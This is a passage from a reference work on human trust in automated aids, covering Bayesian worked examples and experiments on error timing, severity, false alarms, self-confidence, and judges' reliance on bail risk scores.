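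Even if the model gives failures and successes equal weight, a failure lowers trust more than a success raises it whenever trust is above one half. The reason is easiest to see in someone who learns from evidence exactly as probability theory recommends.

### How an ideal learner responds

The following example is this reference's own arithmetic, not an experimental result. A hypothetical learner believes that an aid has a fixed but unknown reliability, and updates their estimate of it by Bayes' rule after each answer. Before using the aid, the learner's belief is a Beta distribution with α = 13 and β = 1, written Beta(13,1). Each correct answer adds 1 to α and each error adds 1 to β, so errors get no extra weight.

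The expected reliability is 13/14, or 92.9 per cent. This is about what students in the soldier task expected of their automated aid.

| What happens next | New totals | Expected reliability | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aid is right | 14 and 1 | 93.3% | +0.5 points |
| The aid is wrong | 13 and 2 | 86.7% | −6.2 points |

One error lowers the learner's expectation 13 times as far as one success raises it. After the error, it takes 13 successes in a row to bring the totals to 26 and 2 and return the expectation to 92.9 per cent. To an observer, the learner seems to punish the aid severely and forgive it slowly, but it gives every answer equal weight.

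The same holds for any starting belief of this kind. If *m* is the expected reliability and *n* is the sum of the two totals, an error lowers the expectation by *m*/(*n* + 1) and a success raises it by (1 − *m*)/(*n* + 1). The fall is therefore *m*/(1 − *m*) times the rise, which is the expected odds that the aid is right. An error changes the expectation 4 times as much as a success when the expected reliability is 80 per cent, 9 times as much at 90 per cent, and by the same amount at 50 per cent.

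These odds make sense because surprising events carry more information. A learner who expects a correct answer has already allowed for it, so getting one changes the belief little. An error is less likely, so it changes the belief more. At 80 per cent, the learner expects four small rises for every large fall. These cancel exactly, so the learner expects no change on average. If errors lowered the belief only as much as successes raised it, someone with an accurate view of an 80 per cent aid would become more and more optimistic about it.

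The learner's confidence affects how much each error or success changes their expectation, but not the ratio between the two changes. Someone who starts with totals of 130 successes and 10 errors has the same expectation of 92.9 per cent, based on ten times as much experience. An error lowers it by 0.7 points, and it still takes 13 successes to make up for that error, because each success also counts for less. The inertia that Yu and colleagues observed is therefore what one would expect from a sensible learner.

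In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), people watched a robot clear a table and could step in to stop it. People with higher trust appeared to lose more of it when the robot failed, and people with lower trust appeared to gain more when it succeeded. An ideal learner would do the same. High expectations make an error more damaging to trust here without any special intolerance of machines, so the perfect automation schema may partly describe ordinary learning by people who start out optimistic.

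### Do people overreact?

If the three groups in Yang's experiment were about the same size, the aids were right 80 per cent of the time on average. An ideal learner who knew this rough average would lose four times as much trust after an error as they gained after a correct answer. The observed ratios were 2.6 and 3.1 to 1, so by this comparison people reacted to errors a little less strongly, relative to successes, than they should have.

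The comparison is weak evidence because Yang and colleagues pooled the three groups after finding that the aid's reliability did not significantly affect the size of the changes in trust. The ideal ratio would be about 2.3 to 1 for the 70 per cent aid and 9 to 1 for the 90 per cent aid, so a pooled figure cannot show whether each group's ratio was right for its own aid. If reliability made no difference, users of the most reliable aid probably reacted too weakly to its errors relative to its successes, and users of the least reliable aid perhaps reacted slightly too strongly.

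The other reason is that trust ratings are not probabilities. At the end of the experiment, the three groups' ratings averaged about 71. If we read that as an expected reliability of 71 per cent, the ideal ratio drops to about 2.4 to 1, and people appear to have reacted slightly too strongly. Ratings also depend on things other than how often a system errs. Ebinger's drivers gave the automation an average of 5.7 out of 7 on a sunny drive, but 3.8 on a drive with heavy rain, slight swerves and half their payment apparently at stake. Part of that drop could reflect what an error might cost them.

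The spacecraft experiment allows a different kind of check, because we can compare the whole course of trust with the ideal. Suppose a learner starts with totals of 19 and 1, and so expects the aid to be right 95 per cent of the time. This assumption is reasonable for students who had heard that the aid was highly reliable. The table follows this learner through each group's experiences.

| Stage | Failure at the start and the end | Failure at the end only |
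|---|---|---|
| Before the session | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| After the early failure | 90.5% | (no failure) |
| After 20 correct diagnoses | 95.1% | 97.5% |
| After the final failure | 92.9% | 95.1% |

The students' ratings followed much the same pattern as the ideal learner's. After an early failure, trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to return to its previous level, and it stayed below that of the group without an early failure. A second failure lowered trust less than the first. In the group that saw only the final failure, trust ended close to where it began, slightly lower for the students and slightly higher for the ideal learner. Failures do have much stronger effects than successes, as Reichenbach and colleagues infer from the 20 diagnoses, but an ideal learner with this starting belief would need 19. The experiment cannot show whether the falls were the right size, because nobody knows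 how many points on a ten-point trust scale should correspond to a drop of 4.5 percentage points in reliability.

Yu and colleagues' data fit less well. A single failure lowered trust by 0.17 on their scale from 0 to 1, and a run of four successes raised it by 0.20, so it took about four successes to make up for one failure. That would be about right for an aid expected to be correct 80 per cent of the time. But two failures in a row lowered trust by 0.32 in total, and three by 0.58, so the third lowered it more than either of the first two. If the aid's reliability is fixed, an ideal learner should lower their expectation slightly less with each further error. Starting from 92.9 per cent, three errors in a row would lower it by 6.2, 5.4 and then 4.8 percentage points.

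Runs of three failures were rare and came mostly from the least accurate aid, so this result may be unreliable. It also has a sensible explanation. The ideal learner above, like Guo and Yang's model, assumes that the aid's reliability never changes. Real equipment can break, and three errors in a row are much more likely from a broken aid than from a good one. A user who allows for a breakdown should become more alarmed as a run of errors continues.

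The possibility of a breakdown can also justify fast recovery. Suppose that after a swerve, a driver thinks there is an even chance that the fault is still present, and that a lasting fault would have an even chance of showing up in any given minute. One uneventful minute lowers the probability of a lasting fault from 50 to 33 per cent, and five lower it to 3 per cent. A driver who reasons this way would lose a lot of trust at once and regain nearly all of it within a few minutes, as Ebinger's drivers did. Their fast recovery therefore does not prove that the original fall was unwarranted, because before those uneventful minutes they had no way to know that the fault had gone.

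Trust in the 70 per cent aid declined over the 30 trials, while trust in the 80 per cent aid held up, so Yu and colleagues suggest that an aid needs an accuracy somewhere between these figures to keep its users' trust. The ratios in Yang's data point to a similar level. If an error lowers trust three times as much as a correct answer raises it, gains and losses balance when the aid is right three times as often as it is wrong, or 75 per cent of the time.

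This threshold is not fixed, however. If the ratio stayed at 3 to 1, trust in a 70 per cent aid would keep falling until it reached zero, and trust in an 80 per cent aid would climb to its maximum, but in Yu's experiment trust in both levelled off. An ideal learner loses trust in an aid when it does worse than expected, so the same 70 per cent aid would lower the trust of someone who expected 90 per cent and raise the trust of someone who expected 60.

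### What would count as a mistake

An ideal learner also loses more trust after an error than they gain after a success, so researchers need other evidence to show that people are biased. They could look for reactions to things unrelated to the aid's reliability. Outcome bias is one example, because a wrong recommendation is equally wrong whether or not the user suffers its consequences. Yang's result suggests outcome bias, though people's own choices make it harder to interpret.

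Failing to respond to evidence would also be a mistake. The disbelievers in the drone experiment kept their trust very low for 100 trials with a detector that was right at least 70 per cent of the time. If they believed it was nearly always wrong, they had learned almost nothing from watching it. But they may have known quite well how accurate it was and still refused to call it trustworthy.

Asking people to estimate the aid's reliability would help separate these possibilities, because researchers could compare each estimate with what an ideal learner would conclude from the same answers. After every trial in the drone experiment, people did report how reliable they thought the detector was, but Guo and Yang modelled their trust ratings instead. Researchers would also need to know each person's estimate before the first trial and how sure they were of it. Without this, researchers couldn't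 rule out that an unusually large fall reflected a weakly held opinion, which new evidence should change a lot.

Losing trust is most clearly a mistake when a person's choice goes against what they have seen. Many of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants, for example, bet on a human forecaster after watching a model do better.

Even when a fall in trust is justified, the aid may still be the better choice. An ideal learner might get 80 per cent of cases right alone and initially expect the aid to get 92.9 per cent right. That learner should stop following the aid only after it makes three errors in a row, when its expected reliability drops to 76.5 per cent, below the learner's own.

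## Which errors cost the most trust, and does it matter when they come?

An ideal learner who assumes that an aid's reliability never changes ignores the order of its errors. After 13 correct answers and one error, the learner expects the same reliability whether the error came first or last. People may be affected by the order. An early error could reduce trust more because it creates a first impression that affects how people judge everything the aid does later. But a late error could instead reduce trust more because people remember it best and no correct answers follow to offset it.

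Experiments with robots have differed on whether early or late errors damage trust more. Luebbers and colleagues found that people lost more trust in a robot when it failed at the end of a task than when it failed earlier, while Rossi and colleagues found that severe errors did more damage at the beginning. *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) cites both findings and tests timing and severity together.

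### A single false alarm

In September 2024, Freel and colleagues showed 364 people 14 images each, each labeled by a simulated AI classifier. Some participants imagined they were military operators looking for security risks, and others imagined they were moderators protecting teenagers from harmful content on social media. They said whether they agreed with each label and then learned the correct answer. The classifier made either no errors or one false alarm, which came first, last or at a random point. The false alarm was either severe or minor, according to ratings from 117 other people.

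Participants rated their trust only once, after the last image, on a questionnaire scored from 1 to 5. The table shows the averages.

| | Error first | Error at a random point | Error last | No error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe error | 2.98 | 3.05 | 2.72 | 3.40 |
| Minor error | 3.24 | 3.27 | 3.30 | 3.26 |

The last column has two figures because the researchers also divided the people who saw no errors into "severe" and "minor" groups. The 0.14 gap between those groups is a rough guide to how much averages can differ for reasons unrelated to errors.

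Across both levels of severity, trust averaged 3.11 after an early error and 3.01 after a late one. Minor errors did not reduce trust, regardless of when they came, so severe errors account for the whole effect. Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe error came last.

The evidence that a severe error does more harm late than early is weaker than these averages suggest. The significant comparisons that Freel and colleagues list compare a late severe error with a minor error or no error, not with an early severe error. If the groups were about equal in size, the gap between 2.98 and 2.72 is slightly less than two standard errors, so it would narrowly miss the usual threshold for significance even without a correction for multiple comparisons.

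All the significant comparisons were in the military setting, where a late severe error left trust 0.74 to 0.91 points lower. In the social media setting, trust was 0.55 points lower after a late severe error than after no error, but this difference was not significant. Freel and colleagues conclude that people forgive less when the stakes are higher. However, when they compared the two settings directly, the effects of timing and severity did not differ significantly. The social media groups may have reacted in much the same way but been too small for the effect to reach significance.

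People have some reason to care about severity. Participants answered questions about whether the classifier was risky to use and could have negative consequences, and a severe error is evidence of both. One participant said, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." Another complained that the mistake could have led to deaths "in a scenario where a human would not have made that mistake". This suggests that some severe errors also looked like errors on easy items, which are especially damaging to trust. The 117 raters judged only severity, so the experiment can't separate the effect of severity from the effect of failing on an easy item.

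Asking about trust only at the end also favours the prediction that late errors do more harm. By then, people whose error came first had seen 13 correct labels after it, while those whose error came last had seen none. One participant in the social media setting described moving from "bad AI tool" to "surprisingly really good AI tool" after an early error. If the researchers had asked after the second image, early errors would probably have looked worse.

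### Late errors in a longer session

Late errors also damaged trust more in an hour-long experiment. Sanchez (2006), in *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*, had 60 younger and 60 older adults operate a simulated farm vehicle with an aid that warned them of deer. The hour was divided into 240 periods of 15 seconds, and the aid was wrong in 11 of them, making it 95.4 per cent reliable. Depending on the group, the errors came throughout the hour, only in the first half, or only in the second half. At the end, the group that had errors only in the second half trusted the aid less than either of the other groups did.

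Recent memory of an error cannot be the whole explanation, because people in the "throughout" group also encountered one in the 58th minute. Sanchez suggests that half an hour of perfect performance may have raised expectations, which made the later errors more damaging to trust.

People who saw the errors late might also have concluded that the aid was getting worse. In the second half, it was right in only about 91 per cent of periods for them, while for the group with early errors it was right for the whole half hour. Someone predicting how well the aid would work next would be right to trust it more after early errors than after late ones. Giving more weight to recent errors is a mistake only if the aid's reliability is stable.

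Younger adults' estimates of the aid's reliability support this reading. The timing of the errors significantly affected their trust but not their estimates. They may have judged the aid's reliability over the whole hour fairly accurately but still doubted it because it had recently started to fail. Older adults, however, gave both lower estimates and lower trust ratings after late errors.

### First impressions and expertise

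Early errors damaged trust more than late ones in an experiment by Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), reported in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*. They analysed data from 111 people, some of whom had studied entomology at university for at least a year, while the rest knew little or nothing about it. Participants looked at 40 pictures of insects and related animals, each with a name given by a simulated classifier and a highlighted area meant to explain that name. The classifier was right about 19 pictures and wrong about 21. Participants saw either all the correct names first or all the wrong ones first, and rated their trust from 1 to 7 after every five pictures.

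The order of errors and correct names affected average trust only among people with training in entomology. Those who saw the errors first trusted the classifier less than every other group, and their trust rose only slightly when it began to get the names right. One of them noticed the improvement but had found the earlier errors "too scandalous". Trained participants who saw the correct names first started with high trust and lost it as the errors appeared.

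Novices trusted the classifier regardless of when its errors came, and they overestimated its accuracy, probably because they could not recognise most of them. But in Freel's experiment, the researchers revealed the correct answer after every image, so participants did not need expertise to notice an error.

Expertise may therefore matter mainly by helping people spot errors. Sanchez also tested 20 young adults who had operated farm vehicles. They checked the aid's alarms more often than young adults who had not, but their trust ratings were no different. Anyone can recognise a deer, so their experience didn't help them see when the aid was wrong.

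Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021), in *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, studied first impressions over a longer period. Their 201 participants looked for student housing on a simulated website in three sessions, two days apart. They could ask an aid to suggest a house and check the suggestion against a list of requirements. Within a session, the aid's suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. On average, 62 per cent of those who asked for a suggestion submitted it when it was correct, compared with 15 per cent when it was wrong.

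Participants filled in a trust questionnaire after each of three sessions. Among those whose aid was accurate in only one session, average trust was higher when that session came first than when it came last. Among those whose aid was accurate in two sessions, the timing of the faulty session made no significant difference, though with only about 25 people per group, the experiment could have missed a modest one. People who had one faulty session followed by two accurate ones trusted the aid more after each accurate session, so a bad start did not prevent recovery.

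### The effect of when researchers measure trust

These experiments disagree partly because they scored trust differently. Freel and Sanchez measured trust at the end, whereas the main results from Nourani and Tolmeijer are averages of ratings taken along the way. Early errors lower an average more than late ones, even if the person has no bias towards first impressions, because trust is low for more of the ratings.

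The table shows this for the ideal learner described earlier, who starts with totals of 13 and 1. The learner estimates reliability after every image in Freel's sequence and after every five in Nourani's. These are worked examples, not experimental results.

| Sequence | Average estimate | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 error, then 13 correct | 90% | 93% |
| 13 correct, then 1 error | 95% | 93% |
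| 21 errors, then 19 correct | 52% | 59% |
| 19 correct, then 21 errors | 83% | 59% |

The learner ends with the same level of trust whether errors come early or late, but early errors lower its average trust more, by 31 points in Nourani's sequence. The lower average trust of Nourani's trained participants is therefore poor evidence of a lasting first impression. Tolmeijer's result has the same weakness, since a good first session can raise all three ratings, while a good last session can raise only one.

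Other results from Nourani and colleagues are harder to explain this way. At the end, they asked everyone to estimate the classifier's overall accuracy. Trained participants who had seen the errors first gave lower estimates than those who had seen them last, although both groups had seen the same 40 answers. This is good evidence that the early errors influenced their final judgement. On the trust questionnaire that followed the task, the effect of order was not quite significant (p = .055).

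The experiments also differ in how much goes wrong at the start. Freel's participants saw one early error and no others, while Nourani's saw 21 errors in a row from a classifier that was right less than half the time. People may readily forgive a single early error but stop trusting an aid that fails repeatedly. Nobody has shown that one early error in an otherwise good record does lasting damage to trust in these tasks.

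The better measure for a manager depends on the decision. Trust at the end of a trial is more relevant to whether staff will accept the aid's next recommendation, and average trust over the trial better reflects how they felt while using it.

### False alarms and misses

An aid's mistakes can separately affect people's trust in it when it sounds an alarm and when it stays silent. In Sanchez's experiment, some participants experienced ten false alarms and one miss, while others experienced ten misses and one false alarm. Participants lost one acre for each error they failed to catch, whichever kind it was. The table shows what each group could learn about the aid.

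| | Alarms that were false | Silent periods with a deer present |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly false alarms | 10 of 60 | 1 of 180 |
| Mostly misses | 1 of 51 | 10 of 189 |

Participants could check the aid by pressing a key to see the view outside, but this interrupted a second task. When the aid's errors were mostly false alarms, people looked more often during alarms. When its errors were mostly misses, they looked more often during silence, so both groups checked more when their aid was more likely to be wrong. Reliability alone could not have predicted this difference, because both aids were right 95.4 per cent of the time.

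People learned this faster for silence than for alarms. When errors were spread throughout the hour, younger adults using the two kinds of aid began to differ in how they behaved during silence in the first half hour, but they did not differ in how they behaved during alarms until the second. Those whose aid mostly made misses kept checking alarms for about 30 minutes, although every alarm in the main session had been correct. Sanchez suggests that an alarm is harder to ignore than silence.

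Misses lowered trust more than false alarms did, but the two groups gave similar estimates of the aid's reliability. Trust may have differed because misses create more checking, which makes an aid less helpful even if it is right equally often. Someone who doubts the alarms has to check 60 of them in an hour, while someone who worries about misses has to keep looking for nearly all of the remaining time.

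Sanchez reviews earlier experiments with conflicting results on which errors reduce trust more. In a 2001 driving simulation by Gupta, Bisantz and Singh, people trusted a skid warning less when it tended to come too early than when it tended to come too late. Dixon and Wickens (2003) found that people gave lower estimates of an aid's reliability after misses than after false alarms, but they found no difference in trust in their 2004 follow-up. Misses and false alarms also had similar effects in Madhavan and colleagues' soldier-like search task, described earlier. These results don't support a general ranking, and the effect on trust probably depends on the consequences of each error and how easily people can check.

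The effects of false alarms and misses on behaviour also vary between studies. Cotte, Meyer and Coughlin (2001) found that people in a driving simulator drove faster with a collision warning that gave many false alarms than with one that missed many obstacles. They seem to have learned that when the system gave no warning, they could rely on the road being clear. But Maltz and Shinar (2004) found that false alarms made drivers slow down unnecessarily, while misses had no significant effect on their driving.

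### The cry-wolf effect

In the cry-wolf effect, people ignore alarms because so many are false. Sanchez argues that in many experiments on this effect, participants could agree or disagree with an alarm but could not check it, so they could show distrust only by ignoring alarms. When people can check, researchers seldom see the effect, and distrust instead leads people to spend more time and effort checking.

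The 2003 experiment by Dixon and Wickens is an exception. Participants operated a simulated drone, and an alarm helped them notice system failures that they could also see on gauges. When the alarm was right 67 per cent of the time and all its errors were false alarms, people detected fewer failures than those whose alarm made only misses, and fewer than those with no alarm. Participants were also doing two other tasks, which may have left them too busy to check the gauges after every alarm.

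Ignoring alarms is sometimes the right choice. Suppose checking an alarm takes one minute and missing a real hazard wastes an hour. If one alarm in six is true, each check saves ten minutes on average, but if only one in 100 is true, it saves 36 seconds, less than the check takes. The cry-wolf effect is disuse only when responding to the alarms would give better results.

This calculation helps to explain why some users tolerate many false alarms. In Sanchez's experiment, five out of six alarms were true even in the group where most of the system's errors were false alarms, and the average look outside took less than a second. A much smaller share of TREWS alerts were true, but clinicians still evaluated most of them, perhaps because sepsis can kill and they could examine the patient. This is evidence against the idea that frequent false alarms always make people ignore a system, but it is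 limited because the software prompted clinicians to respond.

### Slips, lapses and mistakes

Errors can also differ in what they seem to reveal about a machine's abilities. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses three categories from research on human error. A slip is a physical failure in carrying out a correct plan, a lapse is losing a correct plan partway through, and a mistake is a wrong plan.

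The researchers showed 326 people videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in a bin. Before each video, participants bet $2 of their payment on either the robot or a coin toss, and rated their confidence in that bet from 1 to 5. The researchers combined the bet and the rating into a score from −5 (great confidence in the coin toss) to 5 (great confidence in the robot). The table shows how much the score changed after one video of a failure, with about 30 people in each group.

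| What the robot did | Type of failure | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle because its gripper did not open | Slip | −3.40 |
| Reached for the bottle and froze | Lapse | −2.46 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | Mistake | −1.68 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | Mistake | −0.67 |
| Put a reusable flask in the bin | Mistake | +0.19 |

Mistakes did the least damage, perhaps because they showed that the robot could at least pick something up and move it. One participant who saw the stapler go into the bin wrote that the robot was capable but might not choose the right item. However, the evidence that the types of failure differed is weak, because the difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests (p = .034 before, .068 after). Also, 42 per cent of those who saw the robot throw away the flask thought it had succeeded, and their confidence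 held up because they had not noticed a failure.

The same order may not hold for decision aids, because the robot did the task itself instead of giving advice. A bag scanner has a lapse if it freezes and makes a mistake if it identifies a hairdryer as a gun. The mistake casts doubt on the scanner's ability to recognise objects, which is the one ability the guard needs it to have. The robot's mistakes did not cast doubt on its ability to grip and move things, which its task also required.

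In Violette and colleagues' study, everyone who saw the robot fail saw the failure first, followed by two videos of it succeeding. After those videos, 95 per cent of all participants bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3 out of 5. People whose first video had shown only a failure still gave it a lower average score than everyone else (3.88 compared with 4.58). But they had also seen one fewer success, so the result does not show that the early failure itself had a lasting effect.

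## Do people stop using an aid they distrust?

People do not always stop using automation when they lose trust in it. In 1994, Lee and Moray reported from experiments with the simulated pasteurisation plant that people tend to use automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in their own manual control.

Suppose two operators rate their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own ability on a scale from 0 to 10. One gives the automation 7 and herself 9, so she works by hand. The other gives the automation 4 and himself 2, so he leaves it running even though he trusts it less than she does. An operator who gets better at the job could also stop using the automation without losing any trust in it.

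Lee's doctoral dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), describes four experiments with the plant. In the second, a time-series model based on trust, self-confidence and each operator's individual bias accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 per cent of the variance in use of the three automatic controllers. The third experiment used different faults and gave similar results, and the individual biases matched operators' general attitudes towards automation.

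The model's good fit does not show how much trust itself contributed. According to Dzindolet and colleagues (2001), participants in Lee and Moray's experiments rarely switched between manual and automatic control during a session, even after a failure. When people mostly repeat their last choice, a model that predicts later choices from earlier ones will fit well whether or not trust matters much.

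Operators also kept manual control when it was going badly. In Lee and Moray (1992), *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, operators took over by hand when faults made automatic control impossible. But when disturbances interfered with manual control, very few switched to the automation, even when staying in manual led to a catastrophic failure. Turning on the automation took no more keystrokes than a manual command, so effort cannot explain their reluctance. If failure had lowered their confidence in themselves, more of them should have switched. Perhaps it didn't, or perhaps people are reluctant to hand over a process that is already out of control.

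Later work supports the importance of self-confidence. De Vries and colleagues found that the difference between trust and self-confidence strongly predicted whether people used automation (cited in Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025, *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*). Participants also tended to trust their own abilities more than the system's. Kantowitz and colleagues found that people whose self-confidence exceeded their trust were more likely to disregard advice, particularly in familiar settings.

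### Advice before and after a decision

In the soldier-detection task, students seemed to rely on an aid too much when they saw its advice before answering. When the advice came afterwards, most of those who knew that the aid did far better than them still chose to be paid for their own answers rather than the aid's.

Choosing their own answers was disuse, because the aid's answers would probably have earned them more. The evidence of misuse is much weaker and comes from *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, in which 91 students looked at 226 slides, either alone or with an aid that was right about 60, 75 or 90 per cent of the time. The researchers measured misuse by the error rate when the aid was wrong (27 per cent) and disuse by the error rate when it was right (13 per cent).

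Anyone who gives sensible weight to useful advice will also make more errors when the advice is wrong. Suppose a student is certain and correct on half of the slides, is right 80 per cent of the time on another quarter, and can only guess on the rest. The aid is equally reliable on all three kinds of slide. The student knows all this and, for each kind, follows either the aid or their own judgement, whichever is more accurate. The table compares this student's results with those of a student who ignores the aid.

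| Student's approach | Errors when the aid is wrong | Errors when the aid is right | All answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the aid | 17.5% | 17.5% | 82.5% |
| Uses a 60% aid sensibly | 30% | 5% | 85% |
| Uses a 75% aid sensibly | 30% | 5% | 89% |
| Uses a 90% aid sensibly | 50% | 0% | 95% |

The researchers' measure classes every student who uses the aid sensibly as more prone to misuse than disuse. The student with the 90 per cent aid scores worst on this measure, despite getting the most answers right. The student who ignores the aid appears perfectly balanced, despite getting the fewest answers right.

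The real students' error rates differed by 14 percentage points, less than the 25 to 50 points in the example. If anything, this suggests that they gave the advice too little weight. The comparison is rough because the mix of slides is invented and the researchers estimated error rates with signal detection theory instead of counting mistakes. Still, the two error rates alone do not show that students followed the aid too often.

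Students relied on the aids about equally, regardless of reliability, which is better evidence of poor judgement. A sensible user should follow an aid that is 90 per cent reliable on more slides than one that is 60 per cent reliable. The students therefore probably relied too little on the best aid, too much on the worst, or both. Dzindolet and colleagues note that students received the reliability figure early in the task, and suggest that feedback after every slide might have made reliability matter more. To establish misuse, the researchers would need to show that students with a poor aid did worse than students with no aid.

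The two versions of the task also cannot isolate the effect of timing, because only one let students decide slide by slide whether to follow the aid. To isolate it, an experiment would have to change when the advice appears and keep the decision the same.

### Reliance can change while trust stays the same

In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) measured both trust and behaviour throughout one task. Online participants looked at images made of blue and orange squares in a ratio of 51 to 49 and decided which colour was more common. They gave an answer, saw the aid's recommendation and could then change their answer. Over six blocks of 50 trials, the aid's reliability rose from 50 to 100 per cent for one group and fell from 100 to 50 per cent for the other.

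Every ten trials, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I can trust the automated detection system". The researchers also measured dependence, meaning how often participants switched to the aid's answer when it differed from their own. They recruited 139 people but excluded those whose first answers were correct less than 56.7 per cent of the time, which left 40 in each group.

Trust did not differ significantly between the groups or change significantly over time. But dependence tended to rise as the aid improved and fall as it got worse. These two trends differed significantly from each other (p < .001), although neither was significant on its own. The fitted slopes of 0.02 and −0.03 per block amount to a rise of about 10 percentage points and a fall of about 15 over the task.

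Holland and colleagues conclude that dependence can change independently of trust. But their measure of dependence could have changed even if people used the aid in the same way. Suppose a participant's first answers are right 70 per cent of the time. When the aid disagrees, the participant switches in 60 per cent of cases where the first answer was wrong but only 40 per cent where it was right, because people tend to be less sure of their wrong answers. The table shows the results over 100 images if the participant keeps switching at these rates.

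| | Aid right 50% of the time | Aid right 100% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Cases where the aid disagrees | 50 | 30 |
| Disagreements where the first answer was wrong | 15 | 30 |
| Switches to the aid's answer | 23 | 18 |
| Share of disagreements that lead to a switch | 46% | 60% |
| Final answers correct | 65 | 88 |

The switching rate rises by 14 points because a perfect aid disagrees only when the participant is wrong, which is when participants are most willing to switch. That rise is about as large as the changes in the experiment. The effect may have been smaller for real participants, since all the images had nearly the same mix of colours and people may have felt almost as certain of their wrong answers as of their right ones. To rule out this effect, researchers could compare switching rates separately for right and wrong first answers, or ask people how confident they were in each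 first answer.

The example also shows why better final answers are poor evidence that people relied more on an aid. An earlier experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues used the same range of reliability over 300 trials. Trust fell in both groups, even the one whose aid was improving, but performance rose and fell with the aid's reliability. This suggests that people used the advice, since an aid they ignored could not have affected their answers, but it does not show that they used it more as it improved.

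Participants had little chance to notice that the aid was getting better or worse. Holland and colleagues suspect that people lacked the feedback they needed to judge their own performance, and without it they would also have struggled to judge the aid's. The researchers offer a similar explanation for the earlier results. People who started with a poor aid may have decided its advice was not worth considering, and then paid too little attention to notice the improvement. If so, distrust can last because it stops people from gathering the evidence that would correct it.

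### Why people use aids they do not trust

An untrustworthy aid can still save time if its answers are easy to check. Suppose solving a problem from scratch takes ten minutes, checking a suggested answer takes one, and the aid is right half the time. Someone who checks every suggestion, and solves the problem alone when the suggestion is wrong, spends an average of six minutes per problem instead of ten.

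More generally, if solving the problem takes *w* minutes, checking takes *c*, and the aid is right in a share *r* of cases, the aid saves time whenever:

*c* < *r w*

In the example, the aid saves time only if checking takes less than five minutes. If checking took six, the user would spend an average of 11 minutes per problem and do better without the aid. This assumes that checking catches every error. If it often misses errors, the user also has to consider the harm they do.

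Distrust can therefore lead people to check an aid more often rather than stop using it. In the last of Lee's four experiments, operators monitored automation more often when they did not trust it. The spacecraft students and the people watching for deer also checked more when they had reason to expect errors. A hospital that counts how often staff open a program could miss this change, because staff who verify every answer may open it as often as those who accept every answer.

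People with a heavy workload have less time both to do the task themselves and to check the aid. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that people rely on automation more under time pressure, and note that people may rely on flawed automation to save mental effort for other tasks. In *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) found that perceived workload affected whether people chose to use automation, as did the gap between their trust in it and their confidence in themselves.

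Relying on an aid to save effort can make decisions worse. A review by Wickens and Dixon, which Zhang and colleagues cite, suggests that an aid less than roughly 70 to 75 per cent reliable may leave people worse off than no aid. That threshold cannot apply in every case, because a person who is right half the time could gain from an aid that is right 65 per cent of the time. A busy user may also reasonably accept worse results on the aided task to do better on another, so judging reliance by the aided task alone would make a sensible compromise look like misuse.

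People's beliefs about a task also affect whether they use an aid. In visual search experiments by Schwark and colleagues, participants were more likely to use an aid when the researchers labelled the task difficult, whether or not it was. But when tasks labelled difficult also carried higher rewards, participants relied more on themselves. Managers who tell staff that a decision is both hard and important may therefore be giving them one reason to use an aid and another not to.

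Employers can also require people to use an aid, as Duke did with Sepsis Watch. Such a rule makes staff open the program or respond to its alerts, but it has less effect on how much weight they give the advice.

People also cannot always disregard advice that they know to be useless. Zhang and colleagues had students sort shapes into two categories, either alone or with suggestions from an on-screen character. One character was right 82 per cent of the time and another only 50 per cent, which is chance level. Students learned after each trial whether they had answered correctly. Among the 32 students included in the analysis, correct answers took longer with the 50 per cent character than with no aid. The experiment did not measure trust, but it suggests that an unhelpful suggestion can slow people down even when they have plenty of evidence that they should ignore it.

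### Judges and risk scores

Court records show how professionals respond to advice when the stakes are high. In Kentucky, judges who set bail received a score that predicted each defendant's risk of being rearrested or failing to appear in court. From June 2011, if the risk was low or moderate, they also received a recommendation not to require money for release. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) compared decisions before and after this change, using high-risk defendants, who got no such recommendation, as the comparison group.

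The recommendation increased the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail by 10 to 15 percentage points, a relative increase of about 50 per cent. But judges had already been receiving the risk scores, which were still calculated the same way. If the recommendation had only informed judges about a defendant's risk, it should have had no effect.

Albright suggests that the recommendation gave judges reputational cover. If a judge follows it and the defendant commits a violent crime, some of the blame falls on the legislature that introduced it. A clear recommendation may also be easier to act on than a score, especially for a judge who had paid little attention to the scores. Under either explanation, judges could have relied more on the aid without trusting it more.

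The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* reports that the median Kentucky judge still followed the recommendation to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail only 37 per cent of the time. The share of these defendants released before trial rose from 63 to 67 per cent after the state made risk assessment mandatory. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendations. Release rose much less than the use of lenient bail, possibly because many defendants who would otherwise have had to pay bail could have afforded it.

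A judge who overrules the recommendation may still trust the score. Suppose the score indicates a 10 per cent chance of rearrest. A legislator and a judge may both believe this figure, but the legislator may think the risk is low enough for release without money bail while the judge does not. A more accurate score would not settle this disagreement, because it is about how much risk to accept.

Judges whose caseloads included more Black defendants were less likely to follow the lenient recommendation, which widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores. Albright considers this consistent with judges in more racially mixed areas expecting less protection from political blame after a mistake. If that is right, the same aid can have different effects in two courts because their judges expect different consequences for mistakes.

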